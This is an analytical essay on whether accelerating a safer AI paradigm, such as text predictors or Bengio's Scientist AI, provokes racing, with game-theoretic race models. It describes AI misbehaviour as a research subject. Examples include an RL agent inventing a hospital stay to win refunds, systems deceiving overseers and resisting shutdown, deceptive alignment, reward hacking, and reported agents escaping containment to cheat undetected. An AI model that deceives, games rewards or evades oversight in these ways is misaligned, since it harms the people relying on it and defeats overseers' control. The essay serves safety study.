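# Whether accelerating a safer kind of AI provokes racing and shortens timelines

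## What does it mean to accelerate a safer kind of AI?

Accelerating a safer kind of AI means speeding up work on one way of building AI systems so that it becomes highly capable before a more dangerous way does. The proposal assumes that some of these broad approaches, or paradigms, are more likely to end in disaster than others, so it matters which matures first. Critics answer that the paradigms draw on the same chips, investors and researchers, so accelerating one alarms competitors, brings in money and speeds up the whole field, including the developers of the more dangerous kind.

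Most people in this dispute have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, here meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "Timelines" are their estimates of how long it will be until AGI or some other stated level of AI, and an event shortens timelines when it makes that level arrive sooner.

### Predicting text and pursuing a goal

Suppose a traveller wants a refund for a cancelled flight. She could use a text predictor, which is a language model trained to guess the next word in an enormous amount of existing writing. She types the opening of a letter to the airline, and the model continues it the way such letters usually continue. She reads the result, corrects a date and decides whether to send it. Because the model was trained only to guess the next word, its training never depended on whether anyone got a refund.

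Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system by rewarding outputs or actions that score well. A developer using it might have the system conduct the whole correspondence many thousands of times in simulation and reward it whenever the money arrived. The system would then do more of whatever raised the refund rate. That might be polite persistence, or inventing a stay in hospital if airline staff tend to grant refunds to people who have been in hospital. The system could learn to lie without the developer ever asking for lies, because the developer rewarded refunds and lies can produce them.

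The letter-writing model is an example of non-agentic AI, which answers, predicts or explains but does not itself pursue goals. The refund-seeker is agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world. The line between them is blurry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is and how many actions are open to it.

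The same paper collects the reasons many safety researchers feared the goal-pursuing kind more. The invented hospital stay illustrates goal misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the developer wanted. A correct reward can also teach the wrong goal. In one video-game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which usually sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

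Bengio and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable system could seize the mechanism that delivers its reward, just as a bear taught tricks with fish as a cub may notice as an adult that it can take the fish. People would try to stop the system, so it would have a reason to deceive them and to avoid being switched off. More generally, staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, so giving a system a harmless-sounding goal offers limited protection.

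Next-word prediction avoids some of this, though not all, because it doesn't train the model to bring about any outcome in the world. Human writing includes many people who scheme, so a model that predicts it well can produce scheming too. Bereska and Gavves, at the University of Amsterdam, describe prediction-trained models as simulators, which can imitate an agent without being one, and they warn that agents may still emerge by accident or through later reinforcement learning. In this debate, "safer" therefore means safer than other kinds of AI, and even that claim is open to challenge.

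### The systems in between

Raw text predictors make poor assistants. Given a question, one may continue with more questions, since that is how many documents go on. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put it, predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. The remedy they tested at the AI company OpenAI was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings of outputs. It has three steps:

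1. Human contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the language model to imitate them.
2. The contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

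The team hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. That is very little data for a language model, but the effect was large. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model with 175 billion. The new models also made things up about half as often on tasks that required answering from the supplied text.

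This work was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which was responsible for making models do what people intend. It made the models both better behaved and much more useful, so RLHF often comes up in arguments about acceleration as an example of how safety research can also be product development. RLHF also makes the two paradigms harder to distinguish, because it adds reinforcement learning to a text predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object that RLHF rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them, which creates pressure to steer people when the aim was to inform them.

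A language model can become an agent without further training if it is placed in a loop that lets it plan, use tools and act. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes code, a computer runs it, and software called a harness adds the result to the model's input before the model writes again. In the traveller's case, the harness would send the letter, paste in the airline's reply and ask the model for the next move. Bengio's group acknowledges that its proposed non-agentic system, Scientist AI, could be converted in the same way. Someone would only need to ask it what to do to achieve a goal and keep telling it what happened after each action.

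People draw the line between safer and more dangerous AI in different places. Some count language models as safer and agents of every sort as more dangerous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), instead counted language-model agents as the safer kind, because they proceed in steps that people can read. He saw more danger in ever larger models that developers optimise as a single opaque whole. Even so, he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up language-model agents as a way of improving safety.

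His essay also relies on the idea of an overhang, which is unused potential in chips or known methods that could later produce a sudden jump in capability. He argued that if companies spent billions on enlarging language models and only millions on making agents out of them, a small later investment in agents could produce a large and abrupt improvement. Using up that potential early might slow later progress, because the easy gains would be gone. The part of the early speed-up that is offset by this later slowdown is called clawback.

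### The disputed chain of events

Racing means developing or releasing faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a similar definition, under which the competitors may be states as well as companies and the prize may be strategic as well as commercial. The objection to accelerating a safer kind of AI holds that the push sets off a race, in this order:

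1. One developer advances the safer kind, by publishing a method or releasing a product.
2. Rivals notice, and change their minds about what is possible or profitable.
3. The rivals spend more, or take less care.
4. The whole field moves sooner than it otherwise would have.
5. Agentic systems also arrive sooner.

The objection depends on every link holding, and any of them could fail. A rival that already has an equally good model in-house learns little from a competitor's demonstration, except perhaps that the public wants such a model. A rival that does react may only move staff from one AI project to another, which changes the direction of the field more than its speed. Shortages of chips and trained people can also limit what extra money achieves. Christiano thought this was already happening in 2023, with those most eager to scale up pushing hard enough that more enthusiasts would have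 a less than proportional effect. If there is clawback, part of any speed-up is also temporary.

Reassurance can also lead developers to take less care, even if they don't fear a rival. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. A developer persuaded that language models are a harmless kind of AI may therefore test them less thoroughly.

Whether a faster field leads to earlier agents depends on how much carries over from one paradigm to the other. Chips and investors carry over easily, and so does the language model itself, since an agent can be built on it. Commercial pressure also favors agents. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition among companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems. But a boom in text prediction could in principle delay other routes to agents by drawing researchers and money away from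 them. We would need evidence, not just the chain of argument, to know which effect is larger.

### Releases, capability and safety standards

Discussions of an AI race tend to conflate three outcomes. Products may reach the public sooner. Capability may grow faster, so that the best systems can do more by a given date, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Or safety standards may fall, with developers testing less and accepting smaller safety margins. AGI timelines concern capability, so frequent product launches are at best indirect evidence about them.

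Any one of these can happen without the other two. A company can bring a launch forward by releasing a model it finished months ago. It can double its research budget and release nothing. It can also halve its testing and still launch on the planned date, because engineering ran late and it shortened testing to make up the time.

Some writers expect faster AI development to be less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race would both shorten the time left for safety research and drain resources from it. This is plausible where every competitor places enormous value on being first, which is the case the paper considers, but less obvious for companies selling products that customers have to trust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI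 might cause a catastrophe, is more cautious. It lists evaluation, safety margins and deployment timing as separate things that competition may affect, and calls for evidence of each effect in the setting concerned. It also notes that legal liability and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can encourage developers to be more careful.

The recent record is mixed enough to justify assessing the outcomes separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that during 2025, capabilities continued to improve and 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. A published plan is weak evidence of careful practice, and the report warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed first. Still, faster development and more formal safety procedures evidently can coexist.

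### Compared with what?

Whether an action accelerated AI depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Rapid AI progress after an action does not show that the action caused it. If a rival spends more in the year after a launch than in the year before, the launch may have prompted the increase, or the rival may have already budgeted for it.

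Informed people can disagree widely on this. In early 2023, a commenter on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as some $10 billion of additional investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long. The commenter also worried that more companies, and less careful ones, had entered the contest, an effect that a dollar figure doesn't measure.

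"Someone else would have done it" is a legitimate part of such reasoning, but it is easy to misuse. If every developer releases a system because it expects the others to, each may be right about its rivals, yet together they still bring the date forward. The effect of unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down or withholds a system while its rivals can continue, is also uncertain because it depends on what those rivals would do. Restraint causes little delay if a competitor is a month behind, and much more if nobody else was trying.

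ChatGPT is the main test case. It was a language model, a kind of AI that many people considered safer, and it owed much of its polish to a technique from safety research. It was released on 30 November 2022 and drew so much attention that no rival could miss it. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) credits it with record growth for a technology product.

ChatGPT fits the argument imperfectly, though. OpenAI (2022) presented the launch as a step in iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems to the public early so that developers and society can learn from each, and not as an attempt to get a safer paradigm in ahead of a dangerous one. ChatGPT was also trained with RLHF, so it was not a pure text predictor. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year, so the November launch mostly changed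 how many people could see what such models could do. ChatGPT is therefore a fairly direct test of how a striking release affects competitors, but a much less direct test of what happens when a developer makes a research breakthrough in the safer kind of AI.

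## Why would anyone speed up AI to make it safer?

The case for acceleration starts from the belief that somebody will build AGI whether or not safety-minded people take part. If so, staying out only leaves the choice of design to others. Someone who thinks one design is much less likely to end in disaster then has a reason to work on it, even if AGI arrives earlier as a result. But people who reason this way disagree about which design to favor, and some would speed up the designs others most want to avoid.

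### Agents that work in readable steps

Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* contains a careful argument for language-model agents. He wrote it to explain why he had been encouraging ARC Evals, a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities, to publish more of what it learned. Some people worried about AI risk feared that publication would help companies build better agents. Christiano thought this downside was tolerable, partly because he considered language-model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

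Christiano had in mind agents whose parts each do a task people can understand and pass on the result in a form people can read. To handle the traveller's refund, such an agent might write a plan, look up the airline's rules, draft a claim and check the draft against the rules, all in plain English. A more opaque system might take in her request and produce a finished claim, with everything in between hidden in the numbers of one large network. If the two won refunds equally often, he would expect the first to be safer.

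The model chooses each step by predicting what a person would consider a sensible way towards the goal, so something like human judgment guides every step. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score for the system to maximise, which removes the usual opportunity for reward hacking, the kind of cheating that produced the invented hospital stay. People can also read the intermediate steps and intervene. Dividing up the work also allows weaker models to reach a given level of performance. Christiano cared about this because he thought deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but has a different goal that it would act on later, became more likely as developers optimised a more complex model as a single whole.

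The comparison is between equally capable systems, but speeding up agents doesn't hold capability equal. Better agents attract investment in AI generally and leave less time to prepare for its risks. Christiano acknowledged this and called himself ambivalent about the net effect. He tentatively guessed that improving agent designs did more good than harm, partly because he estimated that slower progress later would make up about half of any time lost. He still strongly discouraged deliberately pushing for such improvements, because ordinary AI researchers were already looking for them. For example, people had independently come up with chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. A safety researcher who joins such a search probably has very little effect on its outcome.

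He was much more confident about sharing information. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of publishing what models can do at five to ten times the harm from any resulting acceleration. People who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders. His post is therefore a stronger argument for telling people what agents can do than for making agents better.

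One commenter disputed the premise that future agents would work in readable steps. The commenter expected end-to-end reinforcement learning to be the fastest way to turn a language model into an agent. In this method, developers put the model in complicated environments and reward it for the final result, however it gets there. Such training would teach the model to do more of its planning internally, and the commenter rated it among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano replied that models did smart things mainly by copying human reasoning, and he guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to their performance. He also revised the post to make clear that he meant better ways of dividing up tasks, not better ways of optimising whole agents.

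Later events favored the commenter. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, describes one researcher's disappointed hope that companies would stick to pure language modelling. Reports suggested that reinforcement learning had played a key part in OpenAI's newest models, o1 and o3. Christiano had also written that language-model agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

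This weakens Christiano's comparison as a reason to speed up agents, because whoever makes language-model agents popular can't ensure that rivals build them in the readable way. It doesn't refute the comparison itself, because he wasn't recommending agents trained end to end.

### A tool before an agent

A simpler proposal leaves out agents. It comes from a 2022 comment on *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. The post argued that researchers need to see how advanced AI works before they can make it safe, so research that makes AI more capable may also help safety. The commenter thought this might be true of research on tools, as opposed to agents. They said the field should move its effort from reinforcement learning to language models and treat building systems that act on the physical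 world as taboo. They thought humanity would be in far worse trouble if the first AGI were a robotic system trained by reinforcement learning than if it were a very good language model.

Persuading AI researchers to give up their work for safety research is hard. The commenter expected that persuading them to work on a different kind of AI, as the proposal requires, would be a lot easier.

Another reader objected that a generally intelligent language model sounded like a manipulation machine. The commenter replied that such a model imitates its training text, which contains few examples of anyone successfully manipulating a team of AI researchers, so the model would be unlikely to try it even if it had the ability. It would also stop after each answer, and its operators could isolate and reset it before every new question. The commenter conceded that an extremely capable model might still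 be unsafe, because a system with goals of its own could form inside it during training.

That answer is reasonable for a model that only imitates text, but weak for one that developers have further trained to succeed at some task. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this training. Customers will often prefer an agent to a tool, because an agent can finish a job without a person approving every step and can break a hard problem into easier ones. The proposal therefore works only if researchers build the tool first and then leave it as a tool, and it offers little beyond a taboo to stop them from turning it into an agent.

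According to another comment in the same discussion, the most valuable safety research identifies which kinds of capabilities work people should do at all, and it is useful only if researchers finish it before the wrong kind of AI exists. Anyone who pushes hard on a design before that research is finished is betting that the design will turn out to be the safer one.

### An AI designed to have no goals

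Bengio, who won the Turing Award, would not rely on ordinary language models at all, because a system that imitates people may learn to scheme and protect itself as they do. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed training a system to explain the world rather than imitate people. Their system, called Scientist AI, would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

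If the traveller's letter to the airline mentioned a week in hospital, Scientist AI's training data would record only that she wrote this. Whether she was really in hospital would be a separate, hidden fact. The system would have to estimate the probability that she was by comparing explanations for the letter, such as that she was ill or that she wanted the money. It could learn a lot about lying this way without learning to lie. It would also answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, and its training would never depend on the effects of its answers in the world.

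The paper proposes using the system to help human scientists, and to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating the harm another AI's proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. The case for having such a system early is also political. Bengio and colleagues believe only global coordination can end the race towards dangerous agents, and they hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of AI's benefits more safely.

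Bengio and colleagues argue that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. Scientist AI can therefore serve as a guardrail only if its development keeps pace with the most capable agents, which requires more than a small academic project. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as planning to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

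LawZero's main published advance in 2026 is mathematical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues give a formal safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with a guardrail in place, using it would raise the chance of some specified harm above a set limit. They consider harms too difficult to bring about by a single wrong answer. To cause one, a predictor would have to give many false reassurances that fit together, and very few of all the possible predictors would do so. The central result has this form:

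Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts to favor some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions by how well each performed after release.

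The bound is only as reassuring as the values of C and R in a real system, and those still rest on argument. The paper also sets out what a method for turning ordinary documents into "she wrote that" records must achieve, but it doesn't supply a finished one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. Time may be the bigger problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics think the leading systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

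### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that Scientist AI could be misused. Users might ask it to design a biological weapon or write propaganda aimed at particular voters, and someone could turn it into an agent, by accident or on purpose. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and withhold anything too risky, backed by security measures and law. They stress that technical measures alone cannot deal with these dangers.

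A second copy protects people only if whoever runs the system keeps it switched on, and a thief or a government that wanted a weapon could run the system without it. The 2026 safety case covers neither deliberate misuse nor the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio said even a safe method could be misused and would need strong governance.

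LawZero itself also intends to extend the design to agents, and said in its July statement that this is a direction of its current research. According to Wiblin, Bengio believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. One good reason to try is that most leading companies are betting on agents, and one built around an honest predictor might replace something worse. The 2025 paper also suggests that people may even need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. But extending the design this way makes Scientist AI less an alternative to agents than a different way to build them. If the guarantees don't carry over, LawZero will have helped shorten the period in which only the safer kind exists.

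### Would rivals react to a nonprofit?

LawZero has no shareholders and depends largely on gifts, so it might seem to escape the objection about racing. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* puts LawZero's funds at more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at its launch. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that Canada's government had signed a letter of intent to support it. In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff that month and that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, could see it growing to 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

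This kind of funding removes some of the pressure to race. No investor is waiting for a return, so LawZero can hold a system back. Ramadori told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if competitors' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. An organisation with that attitude wants rivals to copy its safer design, and if they do, the safer kind of AI is more likely to arrive first.

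Rivals respond to what a system can do, though, and its developer's legal form makes little difference. If LawZero showed that its method made better predictions, a company could adopt the method and ignore the precautions. Public money may also add a new rivalry between governments. Canada's AI minister has mentioned LawZero alongside Cohere, a commercial AI developer, and a government that sees another country's state-backed project succeed may want one of its own.

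There is no clear sign so far that LawZero has provoked anyone to race, but this is weak evidence that safer AI projects don't provoke racing, because LawZero is tiny compared with the leading companies. Patriquin puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at US$852 billion. Training a system at the leading companies' scale, which LawZero's plan for a guardrail requires, would be a better test.

The guardrail could also speed up the development of agents without alarming anyone. LawZero's immediate goal is a product that companies can attach to existing models, and one of its vice-presidents told Patriquin that a new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude might follow. Patriquin also reports that distrust of AI is slowing its adoption by businesses, and that major insurers have balked at covering losses from it. A good guardrail would ease those worries, so businesses would use more agents and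 developers would earn more money to build better ones. This effect, called risk compensation, could cancel part of the benefit even if the guardrail worked as LawZero intends.

### What the case has to show

All these proposals depend on the same trade-off, which a short calculation makes explicit. Let p be the probability that the safer kind of AI reaches AGI first. Then:

Total risk = p × (risk if the safer kind comes first) + (1 − p) × (risk if the agentic kind comes first)

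In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the safer kind of AI comes first and 20% if the agentic kind does. If p, the chance that the safer kind comes first, is 0.3, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17%. A push that raises p to 0.5 lowers the total risk to 15%, provided that it changes nothing else.

If the push also makes AGI arrive sooner, people have less time for safety research and legislation, and both risks rise. Suppose they rise in the same proportion. The total is back at 17% once that proportion reaches 17/15, an increase of about 13%, which would put the two risks at roughly 11.3% and 22.7%. Any larger increase means that the push has done net harm. In general, the break-even increase is the rise in p, times the difference between the two risks, divided by the total risk after the push. Other invented numbers give very different margins:

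| Case | Risk if safer kind first | Risk if agentic kind first | Change in p | Total risk before and after | Break-even increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 17% to 15% | 13% |
| Rivals' response halves the rise in p | 10% | 20% | 0.3 to 0.4 | 17% to 16% | 6% |
| The safer kind is only slightly safer | 18% | 20% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 19.4% to 19% | 2% |
| The safer kind is far safer | 2% | 20% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 14.6% to 11% | 33% |

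The risk if the safer kind comes first has to include everything that happens afterwards. A harmless predictor does little good if someone turns it into an unguarded agent the next month, or if a rival's agent arrives a few weeks later and nobody has used the time in between. Either way, the two risks end up similar, as in the third case. Bengio's hope for regulation and his plan for guardrails are both ways to use that time, so the benefit of coming first depends heavily on whether the regulation and guardrails work.

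Christiano's reason for discouraging deliberate acceleration concerns p instead. If ordinary researchers are already making the same improvements, deliberately speeding them up hardly changes which kind of AI comes first. It may not bring AGI forward by much either, in which case it has little effect of any kind.

The harm from lost time is harder to estimate. If each lost year raised both risks by 5% of their previous value, the push in the original example could bring AGI forward by about two and a half years before its benefit disappeared. At 20% a year, the limit would be about eight months. Nobody has measured this rate, and people disagree about which years matter. In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter compared two scenarios. In the first, researchers have ten years to prepare, but only in the last two can they study the kind of AI that will become AGI. In the second, they have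 six years and can study it throughout. The second scenario allows three times as much work on the right kind of system but leaves four fewer years for everything else.

Another commenter thought that early capabilities research could help only if it made AGI arrive more gradually. If it only made AGI arrive sooner, the commenter argued, the effect would be the same as putting every safety researcher into hibernation for the years lost. A defender of acceleration has to predict how rivals will respond, because their response affects both the change in p and the number of years lost.

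## When does one developer's advance make its rivals go faster?

Economists and safety researchers have tried to answer this question with race models, simplified games in which each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work, knowing that the others are choosing too. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. A race model can show which facts about a race determine whether an advance speeds rivals up, slows them down or has no effect on them, but it can't predict what a particular company will do.

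### Getting ahead by skimping on safety

Much of the later work builds on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals that team's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which every team values at zero.

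The range of capabilities, written µ, also matters, because skimping on safety seldom changes who wins when teams differ widely in capability. So does enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

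Safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to overtake a rival, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. At this level of safety, the two effects cancel. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity halves, the teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

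Armstrong and colleagues also make a version of the case for favoring a safer kind of AI. Technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks, so they suggest steering research towards approaches where risk-taking gains little. This recommendation doesn't cover every safer kind of AI, because one could be fairly safe on average and still reward the developer who skips the testing. In this model, that reward starts the race to the bottom.

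### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

A product launch or a published result shows rivals how far its developer has got. In the 2013 model, such knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones are more careful. For full enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

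| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, knowledge creates all of the danger. With five, the crowding has already done most of the damage.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states in which the one with the better score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness. The outcome is close to a coin toss when decisiveness is low, while a tiny lead almost guarantees victory when it is high.

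When competitors' positions are public, those who are far apart compete less, but those who are close cut corners to get a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of these positions is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, and when luck matters enough, nobody cuts corners at all.

A striking launch could therefore calm a rival that learns it is hopelessly behind. Whether it alarms a close competitor depends on how much a small lead is worth. That may be little if customers can easily switch to next month's better model, but it could be almost anything if the first company to reach AGI would dominate permanently. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that leading AI labs were regularly publishing capabilities results while still investing significantly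 in safety, which the 2013 model wouldn't predict. They also warned readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

### A game with two labs

An invented game shows how a safer method can either start a race or make an existing one less dangerous. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go slow or fast. If both go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one is fast, it has a 70% chance. Each fast lab adds h to the chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing, while slow labs add no risk.

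If the rival is slow, a lab can expect 50 from staying slow and 70 × (1 − h) from going fast, so going fast is better when h is below 2/7, or about 29%. If the rival is fast, the lab can expect 30 × (1 − h) from staying slow and 50 × (1 − 2h) from going fast, and the threshold is again 2/7. Each lab's best choice is therefore the same whatever the other does.

Now suppose someone finds a safer method, and both labs adopt it.

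| Change in h | Before | After | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | Both slow | Both fast | 0% to 40% |
| 20% to 10% | Both fast | Both fast | 40% to 20% |

In both rows the method halves the danger of going fast. In the top row, that danger was the only thing holding the labs back, so the safer method starts a race. This leaves both labs worse off, because each one's expected payoff falls from 50 when both were slow to 30 when both are fast. In the bottom row the labs were already racing, so the method makes their race safer.

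The effect of a safer method thus depends on whether rivals were already racing. The same question applies to Google before ChatGPT. A company already moving as fast as it can has little room to speed up in response to a rival's launch, whereas one that was holding back out of caution may have a lot.

Small changes to the game can reverse the result. If a lone fast lab won 90% of the time, the threshold would rise to 4/9, or about 44%. The labs would then already be racing at h = 40%, and the safer method that started a race in the top row would instead cut the total risk from 80% to 40%. Labs are more cautious when they have something else to lose. If each lab in the original game also had an existing business worth 100, which a disaster would destroy, the threshold would drop to 2/17, or about 12%. Both labs would then stay slow when h fell from 40% to 20%.

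It also matters who has the method. Suppose both labs start at h = 30%, just above the original threshold, so both are slow. One lab then develops a method with h = 20%, keeps it to itself and goes fast. Its rival still has only the more dangerous method, but can now expect 24 by staying slow and 25 by going fast, so it goes fast too. Total risk rises from 0 to 50%. This is an example of the racing objection, because progress on the safer kind of AI has brought forward the more dangerous kind. The rival speeds up because the first lab's speed has already endangered its stake and reduced its chance of winning, so it has less to lose by going fast. But it only slightly prefers going fast. If its method had h = 40%, it would stay slow and total risk would be 20%.

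Slow development is perfectly safe in the game, which exaggerates the value of caution. If slow development were also risky, a safer method could do some good even when it started a race.

### When greater safety encourages greater risk

The jump from 0 to 40% is an extreme case of risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same pattern in a more elaborate model of two states competing to deploy a military technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time. In every period it can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

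Making the powerful version safer lowers the risk from anyone who deploys it, but it also tempts states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen the modest version. The added risk from these states can exceed the direct benefit, so safety research sometimes raises total risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce total risk. That level is lower between bitter enemies because they are willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway, and a safety improvement changes their behavior less.

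Stafford and colleagues also examined what happens when one state falls behind. That state tends to wait if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. If it is capable and strongly fears losing, it takes risks, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. This complicates the idea that a developer reduces danger by pulling far ahead with a safer design, since the most dangerous rival may be one that is behind but still close enough to win.

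The distance to the prize matters too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is near and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

- If the risk of a setback is above about 78%, safe development spreads.
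- Between 33% and 78%, developers would do better on average if all of them worked safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the best average result.

A method that reduced the risk from 85% to 60% would move this population into the middle zone, where developers race even though they would be better off not racing. One that reduced it from 60% to 20% would leave them racing, but with much better results. Unsafe development does much worse when the prize is very distant, because the rewards of each step then matter more than finishing first. An advance could therefore encourage rivals to cut corners by convincing them that the prize is near, even if it left the risk unchanged.

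### Rivals that watch and respond

Each of the two labs chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which gives them a chance to avoid a race that neither wants. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyzed two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than capability does at a firm going full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

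Let g be the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes firms that race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing, in which both advance only as fast as safety does.
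- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing flat out is not.

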